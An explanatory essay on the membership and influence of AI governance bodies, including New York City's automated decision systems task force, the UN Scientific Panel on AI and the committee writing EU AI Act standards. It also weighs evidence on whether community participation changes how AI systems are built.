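The law that created the task force required the mayor to include people from charities that represent those affected by the city's systems. But it let the mayor or the chair exclude members from meetings that might involve companies' proprietary information or sensitive police matters, and it did not require the city to follow any of the task force's recommendations.

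The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) lists 20 members, including three chairs who all worked for the city. The table groups the New York members by main employer and Washington's members by the seat they hold. The New Jersey column covers only the outside contributors.

| Background | New Jersey contributors | Washington members | New York City members |
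|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including police | Not counted | 9 | 9 |
| Business | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Universities | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Labour, civil rights and community groups | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 20 |

The three advocates in New York came from groups working on criminal justice reform, transgender rights and the civil rights of Muslims. One of them, Khalil Cumberbatch, had spent five months in immigration detention before receiving a pardon meant to prevent his deportation. Several of the academics also specialised in racial justice or algorithmic fairness. A coalition of critics had recommended some of the members, including Cumberbatch and Whittaker, so the city had not picked only people who would agree with it.

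### The dispute over access

Members from outside the government repeatedly asked to see examples of the systems agencies used. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced the task force, its chairs told the city council that it had not reviewed any. They also said that members had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system and that the city did not plan to give members a list of the systems. The AI Now Institute then published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents.

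According to the official report, some members strongly believed they needed to review real systems, while others worried about privacy, security and trade secrets. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. According to Richardson's report, agencies refused to cooperate or gave selective information about one system. Richardson and the other critics wrote it before the official report came out, which may explain the difference.

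Members needed some knowledge of the systems to recommend procedures for detecting bias, even if, as the city could argue, the law had not asked them to judge any particular system. Without that knowledge, they could not tell whether an agency had the records to follow a recommendation such as comparing false positive rates by race.

The task force recommended that the city assess its highest-priority systems for disproportionate effects by comparing outcomes and errors between groups. The recommendations did not identify bias in any system the city was using. Agencies would seek comments from affected communities only where "legally permissible and operationally feasible".

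The critics proposed a stricter rule, based on the four-fifths rule from employment law. An agency would have to stop using a system that failed the test unless it publicly explained why the system was necessary and why a less discriminatory alternative would not work. Agencies would also have to check how their staff acted on the system's output.

The task force also weakened its advice by publishing only recommendations on which members reached consensus. It acknowledged that this sometimes meant choosing general wording over specific proposals. Some members wanted the office that would manage the city's algorithms to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the task force did not recommend those powers. A consensus rule lets any member block a proposal, which mostly helps those who prefer the existing arrangements, because they need no new recommendation to get what they want.

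When the report came out, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. City Hall said the officer would make the city's use of algorithms fair and transparent. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismisses the post as an attempt to "seem like they did something". A week after the report, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report every year on the systems they used. The bill would have given the task force's members much of what they had asked for.

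### The case for experts and industry

States set up these committees partly because legislators lack technical expertise, which a committee made up only of people affected by AI might also lack. Expertise matters in deciding what agencies should disclose. Vacca's original bill would have required them to publish source code, but the source code of a model that learned from data may reveal little about how it treats different groups. An experienced auditor would also ask for the training data, the model's scores and the outcomes.

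Experts and officials can also judge whether a rule is practical. New York's legal definition was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet that adds up a column of numbers. Some members warned that including so many tools would draw attention away from the ones that mattered. The task force suggested ranking systems by factors like their possible harm, their use of personal data and how easily staff could explain them. Officials could also point out where a proposal conflicted with existing law.

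Another reason to include companies and agencies is that they hold the records needed to find bias, as in the Optum and pymetrics cases. But including them does not guarantee access. Nine of New York's 20 members worked for the city, some at agencies that used these systems, and the outside members still struggled to see any of the systems. An employee can share only what the employer allows, and a company may also want weaker rules for its own products.

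Richardson's report recommends giving committees legal authority to demand information about the systems agencies use, and money to hire independent experts. A committee with both would depend less on its industry members, but would still need people who could interpret the information.

The report also recommends paying members who cannot do committee work as part of their jobs, and covering costs such as childcare during evening meetings. All 20 members in New York served without pay. Unpaid service is easier for a company's policy director or a professor, whose employer may count committee work as part of the job, than for a welfare recipient who would have to miss a shift to attend.

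## Who sits on international, standards and company AI bodies

An AI body can have members from many countries and equal numbers of men and women, yet include nobody from the groups that AI systems treat worse. Member lists usually show nationality and employer, but rarely whether an AI system has rejected a member's job application or wrongly flagged them for fraud. The committee that writes Europe's AI standards does not publish a member list.

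### Countries with no part in AI governance

By September 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 member countries had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The seven included the OECD's AI principles, statements by the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

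Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had taken part in all seven initiatives. No other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on which initiatives the advisory body counted. It left out regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved many more countries.

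The advisory body proposed a global scientific panel, and the UN created one in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks in a yearly report but cannot set rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026.

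The last column of this table counts the nationalities in *Panel Members*, the United Nations' official list. The western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel.

| UN regional group | Countries | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 4 |
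| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 8 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 40 |

The panel is much broader than the earlier initiatives, but the western group still has 38% of the members, although it has only 15% of the countries. Africa has 20% of the members and 28% of the countries.

### Residence, employer and experience

The panel looks less balanced when members are counted by where they live. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that over half were based in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States. Counted this way, Africa's membership fell from eight to three. Adji Bousso Dieng, for example, is Senegalese and teaches at Princeton. Kherroubi Garcia sees some benefit in this, since people who move abroad keep their knowledge of home and gain experience of another country.

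The panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Most members hold university posts, and at least eight currently hold posts at companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The limit of two members per affiliation keeps any one company from dominating, but it does not limit the total number of members from industry.

Candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI had to disclose their conflicts of interest. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

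None of the 40 biographies mentions personal experience of being affected by a biased system. Some members may have had that experience, since short professional biographies would probably omit it, but it was not a selection criterion. In March 2025, before the selection rules existed, *Why the UN AI Panel Must Include Marginalized Voices* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) argued that Indigenous and vulnerable communities should take part in the panel's decisions. The final rules do not mention affected communities, and state only that the panel "may also consult informally with external experts".

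The UN General Assembly could have required more. Earlier in the same session, it had set up a panel on the effects of nuclear war and instructed that panel to take input from "affected communities", among others.

The AI panel's first report came out in July 2026. Tucker and colleagues argue that it concentrates on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and gives much thinner treatment to the inequalities and harms that existing systems cause. They note that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity, and the match doesn't prove that the membership shaped the report. But the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a different membership would have ranked them differently. (Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.)

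### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act does not specify how developers of high-risk systems should measure bias in their data or how much is acceptable. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to cover such details through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

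The committee therefore has to make choices like the one Amsterdam faced, where equalising one measure of wrong flags left another unequal. James Davenport, who convenes one of its working groups, outlined a draft bias standard in a presentation (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The draft covers how to assess bias in datasets and how to reduce it in raw data and in the labels people add. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias". Anyone who wanted to join the group had to ask a national standards body for a nomination.

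The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, says in *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than a result, which makes results harder to enforce. A developer might follow every required step for finding bias and still sell a biased system. The report is by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

### Counting members without a list

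Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer. It then searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as participants.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
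| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The 143 are only part of the committee. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number at over 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to advertise their role, but that seems doubtful, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to do so than a civil servant.

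The committee's own figures suggest that industry is in the minority. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had the majority.

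Both results could be roughly right if consultants were classified differently in each. If all 29 people in the "other" row work for public bodies or for themselves, they and the academics and civil society members make up 65 of the 143. Only seven of the 24 consultants would then need to have called themselves independent to bring the total to 72, just over half. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check who answered or how the task group classified the respondents.

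Better data on the experts' backgrounds may not exist. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The European Ombudsman, who opened the inquiry after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote that the Commission's reply clarified several points but that important issues remained.

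### Seats, votes and the power to refuse

A headcount is also a poor guide to influence. National delegations vote on the draft standards, following positions agreed by committees in their own countries. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees came from industry. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "all have the same line manager".

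EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in setting standards on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They receive public money but cannot vote. None of the four specifically represents ethnic minorities, migrants or disabled people, although Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also takes part.

Members without a vote can still influence the drafting. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the trade unions' organisation, ETUC, leads the task group on inclusiveness. Anyone in a participating country can also comment on a draft during a public enquiry, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. But the newsletter reports that the committee now sets strict time limits for dealing with comments because the standards are late. This could make it harder for small organisations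 to follow up on their comments. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

The clearest change in direction concerned the meaning of "risk". Large technology companies wanted the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI quality. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected disabled applicants, a company using the standard's definition could weigh the harm against its profits. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission separately ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements.

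Critics inside the committee helped expose the problem, but they had a strong position because the Act already defined risk in terms of harm to people and the Commission could reject a standard that did not. They would have less to rely on in a dispute over how much bias is acceptable, because the Act sets no numerical limit.

### Company councils

When Meta set up an AI advisory group in 2024, all its members were white men. The group included executives from Stripe, Shopify and Microsoft but no ethicists, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meta’s AI Council Criticized For Excluding Women And People Of Color* (2024). Meta wanted advice on technology, innovation and "strategic growth opportunities", which business executives were suited to give. Adding women or Black executives would have made the group more diverse, but it still would not have been responsible for addressing bias.

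Geographic gaps have been common too. In an older opinion piece, *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, Gupta and Heath noted that Unicef's expert group on AI for children had nobody from Africa, Asia or the Middle East, where children and young adults are most concentrated. They argued that this matters because words such as "fairness" and "bias" mean different things in different places.

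Every major AI lab runs some form of public consultation, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI site. A consultation can reach far more people than a council, but the lab can ignore what they say.

### Whether participation changes decisions

The same essay cites a review of 80 projects that involved the public in developing AI. In the vast majority, developers consulted particular communities about narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. Amsterdam's fraud model fits this pattern, since welfare recipients got some variables removed but could not stop the project.

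The review shows that participants had little power, but it does not measure how much they influenced the projects. Advisers may persuade people without having a vote, while voting members may agree with everything the developers had already planned. To measure influence, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without participation, or record what the developers intended before they heard from anyone. Neither the essay nor the other works discussed here makes such a comparison, so the case for participation is based mostly on examples and on the argument that people should have a say in decisions about them.

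That argument does not depend on better results, but there are also practical reasons to expect participation to improve them. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that helps decide where to place foster children. Caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves know things about placements that developers don't, and leaving them out can lead to harmful decisions. Mihalcea and colleagues add that participation makes people more willing to accept a technology.

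Greater acceptance is a benefit if people have really shaped the system, but it also gives developers a reason to consult for show. Critics call this "participation washing", or claiming to include people without giving them any power. The essay traces the idea to Sherry Arnstein, an urban planner who in 1969 ranked citizen participation on eight levels. The lowest was manipulation, and the highest was control by the citizens themselves. Arnstein classed consultation, which falls in between, as "tokenism".

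Developers mostly involve communities in the early stages, such as design and data collection. After launch, control returns to the developers or their clients, so communities have no say over biases that appear only in use or return with a later update.

### Binding and traceable participation

Some projects try to give communities lasting control. The essay's writer works with a team in Malawi on a system for reporting crises by voice. Community councils are meant to oversee its data, model updates and decisions about where to use it. A similar project in the Philippines would let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. The essay describes both as early experiments and acknowledges that community decisions take time, a serious drawback in an emergency.

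A more basic problem is that it is often unclear afterwards what participation changed. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) examined documents from four urban planning projects that used AI. In one, 29 workshop participants wrote 440 prompts for a design tool. The documents mostly described participation in general terms and rarely linked a particular contribution to a particular change in the system.

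Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger" to record those links. Suppose parents complain that a hiring model penalises career breaks. The developers would log the complaint, the change they made in response, and a test that scores the same résumé with and without a career break. They would rerun the test on every new version. If the penalty returned, an authorised community representative could have that feature paused. The ledger would also credit the parents for as long as their test remained useful, and the credits could lead to payment.

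Representatives' power to pause a feature would make this much stronger than ordinary consultation. But an organisation would first have to adopt the ledger and agree on what representatives may pause, so the organisations least willing to share power could decline. Mushkani has checked that the record format works, but has not yet tested whether the ledger changes decisions in real use.

### Who may speak for a community

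Giving a community power also requires deciding who exercises it. The OECD essay warns that age, gender and ethnicity affect how much influence people have within a community, and that community control does not automatically solve this. For example, older men might dominate a village council and approve a system that works badly for young women.

Having an expert on a group is not a substitute for having someone who represents it. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN panel, is a leading researcher on children's rights online and can probably explain the evidence better than most teenagers could, but children did not choose her and cannot replace her. The same is true of every other member. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, which protects their independence but means that none formally represents anyone. A delegate from ETUC, by contrast, answers to a federation of trade unions, though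 not to workers outside those unions.

Mushkani's ledger would at least record whether a contribution came from affected people or from someone acting for them. Rahimi-Midani suggests widening the pool of candidates for the UN panel by accepting certificates from existing AI training programmes as qualifications. This would help people without a university career, but it would still favour those with the time to take a course.

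Critics of New York City's unpaid task force recommended paying representatives, which can be expensive. In Malawi, travel, translation and payments to participants together cost more than a typical budget for developing an AI system.
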